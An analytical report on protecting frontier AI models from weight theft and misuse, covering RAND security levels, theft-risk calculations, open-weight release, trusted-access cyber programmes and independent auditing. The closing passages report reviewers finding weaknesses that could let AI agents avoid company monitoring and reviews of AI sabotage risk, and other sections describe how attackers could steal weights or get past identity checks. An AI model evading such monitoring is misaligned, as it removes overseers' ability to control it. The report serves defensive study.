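To work out what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery, planting code in a supplier's software, reading signals that hardware leaks, and armed break-ins. The experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters, and adjusted these placements with the experts so that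 the defences overlap.

SL1 requires the security tools that an average technology company has. By SL3, staff should access the weights through interfaces that let them use the model but make the weights hard to copy. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible only for the state-level attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop, so a developer aiming for a lower level can ignore them.

Frontier model weights take up terabytes, which helps defenders because limiting outgoing traffic can make them slow to steal. Copying one terabyte out of a data centre takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but nearly 12 days if the data centre limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, which gives security staff time to notice. This works only if every copy is behind the limit. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights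 on their own hardware and laptops.

Preparing for SL5 takes years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, that is writing an SL5 standard. A first draft of such a standard covers the slowest work, such as building facilities and buying hardware, which developers would have to start now to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5. Nevo, who co-wrote the 2024 report, also expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources, so defences that stopped criminals in 2024 may not stop them now.

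RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since applied the same approach to research ideas, listing 44 ways to steal them and setting out five matching security levels. Ideas are harder to protect than weights because a brief conversation can reveal one. A rival who learns how a developer trained its model still has to pay to train a similar one, but that model will have none of the developer's safeguards.

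### What developers claim

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security scale. Anterola and colleagues note that its September 2025 framework links level 3 to a model that has helped substantially accelerate AI development. By RAND's definitions, level 3 security should stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not a foreign intelligence agency. OpenAI's April 2025 framework does not tie its security requirements to a RAND level, which makes the two frameworks hard to compare.

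Since May 2025, Anthropic's security standard has excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. But in June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that all frontier developers protect their weights and training systems against threats from inside and outside the company. It listed well-resourced states among the likely attackers. Developers would also test their own defences regularly and give details to a government agency on request. This is a proposal for regulation, so it doesn't show that Anthropic itself can stop such attackers.

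Large models often run in data centres owned by another company. A claim about insiders may cover only the developer's own staff, even though some of the data centre's engineers can physically reach the machines.

### How small the chance of theft has to be

Anterola and colleagues mention theft when they describe trusted access and internal use, but their scalars allow for almost no harm from it. They estimate that internal use adds less than USD 0.01 billion of harm a year. Publishing the weights of Mythos Preview would add USD 135.8 billion, so that estimate holds only if the annual chance of stolen weights becoming public is below about one in 13,600. For trusted access, the scalar of 0.001 for low-skilled attackers implies a chance of at most one in 2,000, even if nothing else gets past the safeguards.

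As an illustration, suppose the listed scalars omit theft altogether, and that stolen weights do as much harm as published ones. If p is the yearly chance that someone steals the weights and they become public, then

harm with trusted access = 0.32 + 135.8 × p (USD billion a year)

| Yearly chance (p) | Harm from theft (USD bn) | Total with trusted access (USD bn) | Below USD 1 bn? |
|---|---|---|---|
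| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 0.5% | 0.68 | 1.00 | At the limit |
| 1% | 1.36 | 1.67 | No |
| 5% | 6.79 | 7.11 | No |

Trusted access is no longer acceptable if the chance of the model's weights being stolen reaches about 0.5% a year, or one in 200. Better jailbreak resistance raises this limit only slightly. Halving the harm that passes through the developer's service would raise it to 0.62%, and eliminating that harm would raise it to 0.74%. Above 0.74%, even internal use is unacceptable, because a thief can steal a model that the developer never released.

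These thresholds come from the same uncited priors as the rest of the calculation. The threshold for trusted access falls to about 0.14% if baseline cybercrime is USD 1 trillion or the harm reference is USD 500 million, and it rises to about 3.4% if baseline cybercrime is USD 100 billion.

The tolerable chance of theft also depends on what the thief plans to do with the weights. A state that steals them may keep them to itself, and the example assumes that states gain very little from the model. If only one theft in 20 led to publication, the developer could tolerate a 10% yearly chance of theft. But that would be a poor reason to weaken security against spies, because the calculation covers only ordinary cybercrime damage. It leaves out what a state could do with the model in a war and how much the model would help the state's own AI research.

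The formula also counts only one year of damage, but stolen weights stay in circulation. At 0.5% a year, the chance that the weights are public by the end of the third year is about 1.5%, and the expected harm from theft at that point is USD 2 billion a year. The expected harm would be lower if other developers had published equally capable models by then.

### Why the evidence gives no yearly figure

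To use this result, a developer would need to show that the chance of theft is well below one in 200 a year. Developers can offer several kinds of evidence about their security, but none measures that chance.

A security certificate shows that an assessor found certain controls in place on a certain date, but not how often a capable attacker would get past them. In a penetration test, a hired team tries to break in, usually under agreed rules and time limits. The developer can fix any weakness the team finds, but a failed attempt shows only that this team could not get in under those conditions. A state agency can spend years trying and can bribe someone.

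Attestation can mean a signed statement from the company, which is only as reliable as whoever signs it. It can also mean a cryptographic proof, produced by the hardware, that a machine is running approved software. The second kind is strong evidence of what the machine is running, but it doesn't rule out misuse by an engineer with legitimate access.

The record of past incidents is the closest thing to a leak rate. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reported the leak of a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so the cases provide little information about break-ins at a developer that keeps its weights on its own servers.

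A record without thefts wouldn't prove much either. By the rule for attacks that all fail, a developer would need about 600 years without a theft to show, with 95% confidence, that the annual chance of theft is below 0.5%. Five equally secure developers who combined their records would each need 120 years. They would also have to know about every theft, and many of the security officials RAND interviewed said most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

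RAND's feasibility scores are not yearly probabilities of theft, because each score describes a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 security. RAND also counts an attack as successful if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights. A yearly probability would depend on how many operations target the developer and how well its own defences work. If there were ten serious attempts a year, each would need to have less than about a one in 2,000 chance of success to keep the yearly probability below about 0.5%. Testers would have to fail about 6,000 times in a row to show that.

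Experts could still estimate the chance directly. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about what less capable attackers could do, but much less about state-level attackers. A single figure from such a panel would therefore hide a lot of disagreement. Even a rough range would be useful, because a developer that put the chance between 1% and 5% would know that trusted access fails on these estimates.

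### What a count of fixed problems shows

In November 2026, Anthropic gave an unusually specific account of its security work. According to Business Today's *Why Anthropic is slowing down its next AI model*, which summarises the second part of Amodei's essay, the company has set up restricted computing environments that make its most sensitive weights harder to steal. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, replaced some third-party software with its own, and begun moving well over 100 people to work on security, alignment and monitoring. Anthropic delayed training its next model partly to make time for this work.

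The restricted environments are probably more informative than the count, because they change who and what can reach the weights. The count shows that Anthropic did a lot of work and that its systems had many problems, but not how serious those problems were, how many lay on a path to the weights, or how many remain. A company could report a high number because its security is weak or because it searches thoroughly.

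A second, independent search would help estimate how many problems remain. If another team found 1,000 problems, and 900 of them were already among the 18,000, that would suggest the first team had found about 90% of the total. There would then be about 20,000 problems in all, including about 2,000 that the first team missed. (These figures, apart from the 18,000, are invented.) The estimate would be too low if both teams missed the same well-hidden flaws, which are the ones a state would look for. An attacker also needs only one working route, so fixing 90% of the problems doesn't reduce the chance of theft by 90%.

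### When the developer publishes the weights

Publishing a model's weights has the same effect as a theft that is certain to happen, except that the developer chooses it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already shared thousands of open text models with the safeguards trained away. At most, a developer can hope to make this training expensive.

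The developer also cannot reverse a decision to publish weights. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with its open model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

Without safeguards, whether a model can be published depends on its capability. At a scalar of 2, an open model stays within the USD 1 billion reference only if public API access to it would add less than USD 0.5 billion in harm a year. Mythos Preview exceeds that limit by a factor of about 136. A model that never completes the 32-step network attack would still exceed it by a factor of about 100, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing, fraud and ordinary malware. By these estimates, developers should not have published many of the open models already in use.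 Either those models are causing enormous damage that nobody has measured, or the estimates of extra phishing and fraud are too high.

A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing certain documents from the training data. This reduces the model's capability, so it isn't a safeguard in the sense used here, but it is more likely to remain effective after the weights are published. Casper and colleagues report mixed results. Some teams greatly reduced what a model knew about biological risks, while a filter tested on gpt-oss didn't work. One successful method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training but also removed many harmless documents. Filtering may be less suitable for preventing hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

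Since anyone can retrain an open model, the developer should test it in the most dangerous form that others could give it. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and found that even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High level. This result supported publishing the model without depending on any safeguard. But the test shows only what one team could achieve with the methods of 2025. Others can keep improving an open model for years with better data and tools, and the developer cannot undo its decision to publish.

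### Proposals for partial openness

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates its safety. It notes that no common standard exists, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Meta prohibited military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

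Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment, in which the developer first offers partial access, watches for unexpected uses and publishes the weights later. This would catch some problems while the developer can still withdraw the model. However, people who know the developer is watching may behave differently, and they can't retrain the model as they could with the weights. A trial that reveals no problems would therefore be weak evidence about what happens after publication, and the developer would still need to test a deliberately retrained version.

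### If a comparable open model already exists

A developer might argue that safeguards on a closed model achieve little if attackers can download a similar one. This argument is weaker the further open models lag behind closed ones. Casper's team puts the lag at 6 to 12 months. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's November essay, reports his view that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He is comparing countries, so his figure is only a rough guide to the lag between closed and open models.

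The argument is partly right. If an open model already gives criminals everything a closed one would, protecting the closed one prevents almost no harm, and theft of its weights matters much less. The restrictions still burden legitimate users.

But two models with similar overall scores can differ in the ability that matters. Suppose an open model is as useful as Mythos Preview for phishing, fraud and ordinary malware but can't complete the 32-step attack. By Anterola and colleagues' estimates, public access to Mythos Preview would then add about USD 18 billion a year instead of USD 68 billion. The maximum allowable exposure would rise from 1.5% to 5.5%, and the tolerable chance of theft from 0.5% to about 2.3%, but public access would still fail by a wide margin.

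A lag of 6 to 12 months is also useful because it can give defenders time to repair their software. Landolt and colleagues found that defenders in their game did best with a head start of roughly 12 to 24 weeks, depending on the version of the game. Safeguards that hold until open models catch up would give defenders at least that long.

The lag may also depend on the safeguards. Anthropic claims that Chinese developers have stayed close partly through loopholes in export controls on computing hardware and partly through large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Anthropic competes with these developers and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. Still, RAND lists distillation among its 38 attacks. If the claim is right, a developer that relaxes its protections because open models are close behind will help the next open models catch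 up faster.

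## Identity checks, monitoring and restricted access

An attacker who can't steal a restricted model's weights needs an account, so trusted access depends on whom the developer approves and how closely it monitors them. By Anterola and colleagues' estimates, trusted access is the only way to give outsiders a model like Mythos Preview while keeping added harm below USD 1 billion a year.

These controls lower different terms in the exposure scalar. Identity proofing confirms that applicants are who they claim to be, and a purpose check confirms that they have a legitimate need for the model. Both lower A, the share of would-be attackers who gain access. Rate limits lower T, the use an attacker gets from an account. Monitoring lowers D, the chance that misuse goes unstopped, but only if someone closes the account when an alarm goes off.

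The fourth term, capability retention (C), usually goes up. Developers set up these programmes because their refusals and filters also block legitimate security work, so they relax both for approved users. If the filters no longer stop anything, C is close to 1. Rate limits and monitoring then have to prevent about 70% of the harm that gets past the identity check, as calculated earlier.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

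OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April it announced that it aimed to expand the programme to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams, SecurityBrief reported. OpenAI's current overview of the programme gives no count of admitted users. In August, OpenAI added two tiers, Blue and Red, under the name Daybreak (The Stack, *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*). Anthropic began in April with a small group of organisations that secure critical software, and since October its Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers.

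| Tier | Who can apply | What approval allows | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on several general models for defensive work, but not on Astra | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, including Astra; a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval | None stated |
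| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | 75 per organisation |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | 25 per organisation |

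An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be an adult on a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a device that proves who is logging in (OpenAI). For organisations, an outside company called Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then judges whether it is suitable (OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*).

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individuals to provide an original government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access must also provide evidence of their work. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified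 testers, and a client reference or a redacted report or contract from the past year.

Anthropic relies on the organisation's word for many of the other safeguards. Applicants for Red Team Access attest that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outgoing network traffic. The identity check covers the organisation and the person who applies, and the organisation then chooses which colleagues get access. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access extends to every user automatically. An auditor who tested only the application form would miss how access spreads to these other users.

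Both programmes restrict people more than they restrict usage. The caps of 75 and 25 limit how many employees can use a tier, but one employee can run many automated agents. Anthropic limits use of Mythos 5.1 on its individual plans, for example to half of the weekly allowance on the Max plan, but this looks like a commercial limit. Neither company publishes a rate limit designed to slow an attacker with an approved account, so there is little evidence for estimating T.

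Some of the programmes also differ from the trusted access in the expected-harm calculation, which assumes that nobody outside the checked group can use the model. GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber are restricted in this way, but ordinary customers can use Astra with standard safeguards, while Daybreak Red customers get fewer refusals. The harm from a release like Astra's is the sum of the harm through the filtered public version and through the programme. For a model at Mythos Preview level, the filtered version alone would add an estimated USD 39 billion of harm a year, so even perfect identity checks could not bring the release below the limit.

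Approval under either programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards. A similar programme for biologists would have to rely more on the initial checks, because an attacker may need only a few answers. The applicant's purpose is also harder to confirm, since most legitimate biologists have no equivalent of a security researcher's public record of finding software flaws. A university post or a laboratory's safety approval would help, but a malicious insider could have either.

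### Why the checks stop some attackers and not others

Anterola and colleagues put A at 0.01 for AT1, the low-skilled attackers, and near 1 for AT5, the states. Low-skilled attackers are numerous and mostly want something quick and anonymous. Passport checks and hardware key registration will deter many of them, and those who persist may not have a plausible story. A state can issue genuine passports in false names. Its intelligence agency can also cheaply register a company, wait a year, hire certified testers and have them report a few real flaws.

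The middle tiers matter more for the verdict, but the preprint gives no access figures for them. If the other barriers let through about a tenth of what gets past the identity check, as they do at both ends of the scale, the scalars imply that the checks admit about 5% of AT2 attackers, 9% of AT3 and 45% of AT4. Trusted access would fail if it admitted about 47% of AT3 attackers. AT3 gangs have money and time, and buying an existing small company would get one past the one-year rule, so 9% seems optimistic for any tier that depends mainly on paperwork.

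More checks of the same kind would help least against states. Information that only governments have, such as which companies are fronts, could help. Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access together with the US government, which might reduce A for AT5 in that tier. Anthropic also considers whether someone could compel an applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

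When a developer offers several tiers of access, attackers will apply for the easiest one that meets their needs. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access, the lower tier, within two days, compared with two weeks for Red Team Access. Defense Access covers malware analysis and confirming that a flaw is real, which are also useful to criminals.

### What an auditor would measure

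The value of A depends on every way into the service. Suppose that in a year 0.5% of low-skilled attackers fool the identity check, 0.3% take over an approved account and 0.4% buy access from someone who has it. Together, these invented figures come to about 1.2%, more than the 1% that the estimate allows.

For the first route, Anterola and colleagues suggest measuring false acceptances, cases in which the check approves someone it should have refused, against IAL2 in SP 800-63A. SP 800-63A is the identity-proofing guideline of NIST, the US standards agency, and IAL2 is the middle of its three levels. IAL2 requires the provider to collect identity documents, check that they are genuine and confirm that they belong to the applicant. An auditor cannot tell from compliance with IAL2 how often a particular provider accepts an impostor. The procedure also does not establish what applicants intend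 to do, so a criminal with a genuine passport of their own can pass.

An auditor could measure the error rate by sending in testers with forged or borrowed documents, or with a mask or recorded video in place of a live face. If about 300 attempts in a row failed, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed. Making this many attempts is feasible for an automated check on individuals, but hardly feasible for Red Team Access, where every fake applicant would need a company with a year's history. Auditors can therefore measure the error rates of automated checks much more precisely than those of company checks, although the company checks protect the most dangerous tiers.

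Anthropic lets a refused applicant reapply after seven days, so repeated attempts raise the risk, as they do with jailbreaks. If each application had an independent 1% chance of wrongful approval, someone who applied every week for a year would have a 41% chance of being approved at least once. Reviewers would presumably recognise a repeat applicant, so the real figure depends on how easily an attacker can reapply under a new name. The audit should report the chance of wrongful approval per attacker as well as per application.

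Account takeover bypasses identity proofing because the check has already approved the real owner. OpenAI requires individual users to sign in with a security key or a similar credential and turns off passwords. If a user's security settings fall below the requirements, OpenAI can withdraw approval and make the user verify their identity again. Anthropic requires multi-factor login for Defense Access, and from 15 December 2026 the login method must resist fake login pages. Until then, any API key for that tier has to expire within seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. None of these measures stops malicious software on an approved user's computer from acting while the user is logged in. An auditor would want the yearly number of confirmed takeovers per thousand accounts and a test in which hired attackers try to take over accounts.

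Resale can turn one approved account into access for many people. If criminals took over 25 accounts in a year and sold access to 100 buyers per account, 2,500 people would have access. Rate limits would restrict how much each buyer could do, because the buyers would have to share one account's allowance. OpenAI forbids organisations to share or sell access without its written consent, and its usual cap on a customer's liability does not apply to breaches of these terms. These terms should deter a real security firm, but not a front company with no assets. Auditors could try to buy access on criminal markets, but counting advertisements would not show how often accounts are resold, because some sellers are frauds and several may be offering the same account.

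OpenAI and Anthropic give no rates for false acceptance, takeover, resale or missed misuse in their descriptions of their programmes. Anterola and colleagues warn that public figures may not exist for every entry in their table. OpenAI acknowledges on its troubleshooting page that a technical fault affected its verification process and that it removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. It does not say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone unsuitable had gained access. A fault of this kind can affect many accounts at once, so a low average error rate is less reassuring.

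### Misuse that developers catch and misuse that they miss

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on misuse they have detected. Such reports are good evidence that certain attacks happen and of how the attackers worked. They can't give a value for D, because they count only what the developer caught. If M accounts misuse a model and the developer misses a share D of them, the number caught is

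caught = M × (1 − D)

The number of accounts a developer bans doesn't show how much misuse it missed. If it reports 100 banned accounts, there may have been 110 misusers, of whom it missed about 9%, or 1,000, of whom it missed 90%. If it reports 200 the next year, misuse may have doubled or monitoring may have improved. Similarly, a programme that reports no misuse may have excellent checks or poor monitoring.

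An auditor could tell the two apart with seeded test accounts. These look like the accounts of ordinary approved customers, and testers use them to carry out realistic attacks against computers the auditor owns. The staff who handle alarms don't know which accounts are tests. The auditor then counts how many test accounts the developer closes and measures how long that takes.

As an invented example, suppose the developer closes 42 of 60 test accounts. The estimate of D is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 43%. If the developer also caught 140 real misusers in the same period, there were probably about 200 in total, with an interval of about 170 to 250. These estimates assume that the testers hide as well as real attackers do. If real attackers hide better, D is higher than 30%, so the auditor would need separate tests for low-skilled and skilled attackers.

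If an attack takes ten days and the developer closes the account on day nine, the test counts as a detection even though most of the harm has already happened. A better measure for the exposure scalar would be the share of the planned attack that testers complete before losing access.

Monitoring is harder in a trusted-access programme than on a public service, because approved users are expected to do things that look like attacks. The same request to exploit a flaw is legitimate if the client agreed to the test and criminal if not, and the developer usually can't tell which. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this again relies on the customer's word.

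Investigators also need records. Anthropic normally requires approved customers to let it keep their data for monitoring, and it wants people to review what the automatic systems flag. But some organisations with an existing exemption can use the programme without Anthropic keeping their data. OpenAI also lets some customers have their data deleted, although for GPT-6 Cyber they generally need an additional safety arrangement. Without stored data, automatic filters can still inspect each request as it arrives, but staff can't search weeks of past conversations for a pattern. An auditor should measure D separately for these customers, who may well include large organisations that a state would like to infiltrate.

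OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes the company's checks as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and as one protection among several. That is reasonable, but the people deciding whether to release a model need to know how much misuse the checks do prevent.

### Legitimate users who are shut out

Critics can object that these checks favour large, established firms. An independent researcher who develops exploits for a living can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Red, because both accept only organisations. A new two-person testing firm may be too young to qualify. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and Anthropic has said that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of demand.

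The companies can reply that most defensive work doesn't need special approval. Anyone can use the generally available models to review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts, and individuals can apply for the lower tiers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces a fund of USD 35 million for securing open-source software. OpenAI offers subsidised access to non-profits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure, but its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying doesn't guarantee eligibility or access to a model. These offers do more for defenders who can't afford access than for those who can't prove they qualify.

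Small organisations can also benefit from the model without using it themselves, by paying a security firm to use it for them. Anthropic accepts applications from firms that want to offer this service. The firm's staff operate the model, and clients receive only a finished product, such as a report or repaired code. This works well for a hospital that has no security team and wouldn't know what to ask the model, but it helps an independent researcher less, because they would be paying a competitor.

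Stricter checks would make this problem worse. In another invented example, 10,000 people apply, 100 of them attackers, and the checks refuse 95% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else. The checks would let in five attackers and turn away 495 legitimate applicants. Neither company publishes its refusal rate, so outsiders can't tell how many defenders the programmes exclude or whether most of those excluded are small.

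## What independent auditors can establish

Developers publish few of the figures used to calculate the exposure scalar. Outsiders can rely on a developer's own figures only if an independent auditor with internal access checks them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes audits in which auditors verify specific claims that a company makes about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if auditing grew.

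### Four activities that people call audits

A company that announces an audit may mean any of four activities. They support different conclusions and go out of date at different speeds.

| Activity | Conclusion it supports | What makes the conclusion out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a safeguard | Testers with a stated skill, access and time did or did not get past this version | Any change to the model, its filters or its tools; a newly discovered attack |
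| Reviewing the developer's evidence | The developer's conclusion follows from the evidence it supplied | A model outside the scope of that evidence; an assumption that no longer holds |
| Checking compliance with a framework | The company followed its own rules in the decisions examined | The next release decision; a revision of the framework |
| Certifying security controls | The stated controls were in place during the period examined | New data centres, suppliers or copies of the weights; new ways to break in |

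A safeguard test result applies only to the configuration tested. A developer can leave the model unchanged but loosen a filter, replace a classifier or send some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and warn that it can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A result can also become outdated when the developer changes nothing. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the discovery of new ways around safeguards among the outside events that call for a new evaluation.

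METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the evidence behind Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. METR could judge whether the argument held together, but for many factual claims it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. Anthropic meant the argument to cover later models within a stated scope, so a review like this can still apply to a new model that stays within that scope.

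An auditor who checks compliance can establish that a company kept its promises, but those promises may require little. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies qualify major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. An auditor cannot find a breach of a rule that lets the company choose whether to act. The rules also change quickly. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026, so an auditor could spend a few months checking compliance with a version that Anthropic had already replaced.

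A certificate for security controls usually stays valid longest, because buildings and staff procedures change slowly and a new misuse filter doesn't affect them. But one new copy of the weights in a customer's data centre could invalidate it immediately.

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat one of these conclusions as a verdict on the whole company. For example, auditors might examine a well-protected public product while staff use an internal version with wider permissions. Or they might find that the public API is well protected but never inspect the servers that store the weights, in which case they can't say whether a release stays within the harm limit.

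### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels do not grade the safeguards themselves, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors can detect | What can still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
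| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; the ability to remove every safeguard; incident and decision records; staff across the company | Negligence, selective reporting and basic security failures in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden systems; long-running concealment |
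| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models, including weights; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in established cryptography |

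In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice and counted METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first examples. They thought AAL-2 could be feasible by the middle of the year, with investment in methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but called both dates uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

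The level an auditor needs depends on which part of the exposure scalar they are studying. At AAL-1, auditors can switch the classifiers on and off and run their own attacks, which lets them study how much dangerous help gets past the filters. To study missed misuse or account takeover, they would need incident records, which come with AAL-2. AAL-2 is also the first level at which auditors check that the model they tested is the one customers use. A company that wanted to conceal a theft for a long time might still deceive AAL-2 auditors, so a sceptic would want AAL-3 before accepting that no theft had occurred.

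A higher assurance level doesn't make a measurement more precise. In the invented example with 60 seeded test accounts, an AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the developer had faked the result, but the range for missed misuse would be just as wide. Narrowing it would require more test accounts.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs USD 300,000 to 600,000, an AAL-2 audit about USD 1 million or more, and audits at the two higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small next to the audit's USD 290 million value in the invented example on the value of information. For a developer, the delay and the risk of exposing trade secrets probably matter more than the expense.

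### The UK institute's five steps

Auditors also need to know what a developer claims its safeguards can do. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers. The institute published a template of questions with the full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*.

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
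2. List the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful help, some keep attackers off the service, and some keep the other protections effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that the safeguards work, such as attacks by red teams. Third parties should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, share the reasoning with outsiders for criticism, and possibly publish a redacted version.

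The steps make a developer commit to a claim that someone else can test. They don't cover theft, so a developer could complete all five and still know nothing about leakage. They also don't include a pass mark. The institute's example of a requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from being able to carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model. A single working jailbreak would breach that requirement, so every system the institute had tested by the end of 2025 would fail.

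A usable requirement therefore has to include a quantity. UK AISI accepts this in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* and asks which measurements a developer should use and what thresholds would match a given level of risk. Its answer is the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which converts the hours a red team needs to evade the safeguards into yearly risk. An auditor could then check the measurement, the conversion and the risk limit separately. The limit is partly a judgement about how much harm to accept, and auditors have no special authority on that.

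### What outside reviewers found in 2025 and 2026

Government institutes did some of the most detailed safeguard testing of 2025. In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the product, later attacked the released version, and found two new vulnerabilities. CAISI first thought that attackers couldn't use them, so a shorter review might have reported both as harmless. After more work, it combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time.

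The UK institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that OpenAI gave the institute internal policies and unreleased versions of models with some protections removed, and met with it every week. The institute's researchers filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering changes, updated enforcement and retraining. This is close to the evidence needed for a release decision, because the testers attacked the safeguards against outside misuse and could compare them with weaker versions. But the public account of both projects comes from OpenAI, which chose what to include.

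METR's role has become more formal. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said it had only piloted informal evaluations with companies and did not yet have formal arrangements. From October 2025 to November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them. The reviews cover sabotage, misalignment and automated AI research, and none is mainly about safeguards against outside misuse.

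METR has also tried to defeat the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. They could read internal code and documents and question some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and required the devices they used to stay there. They found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

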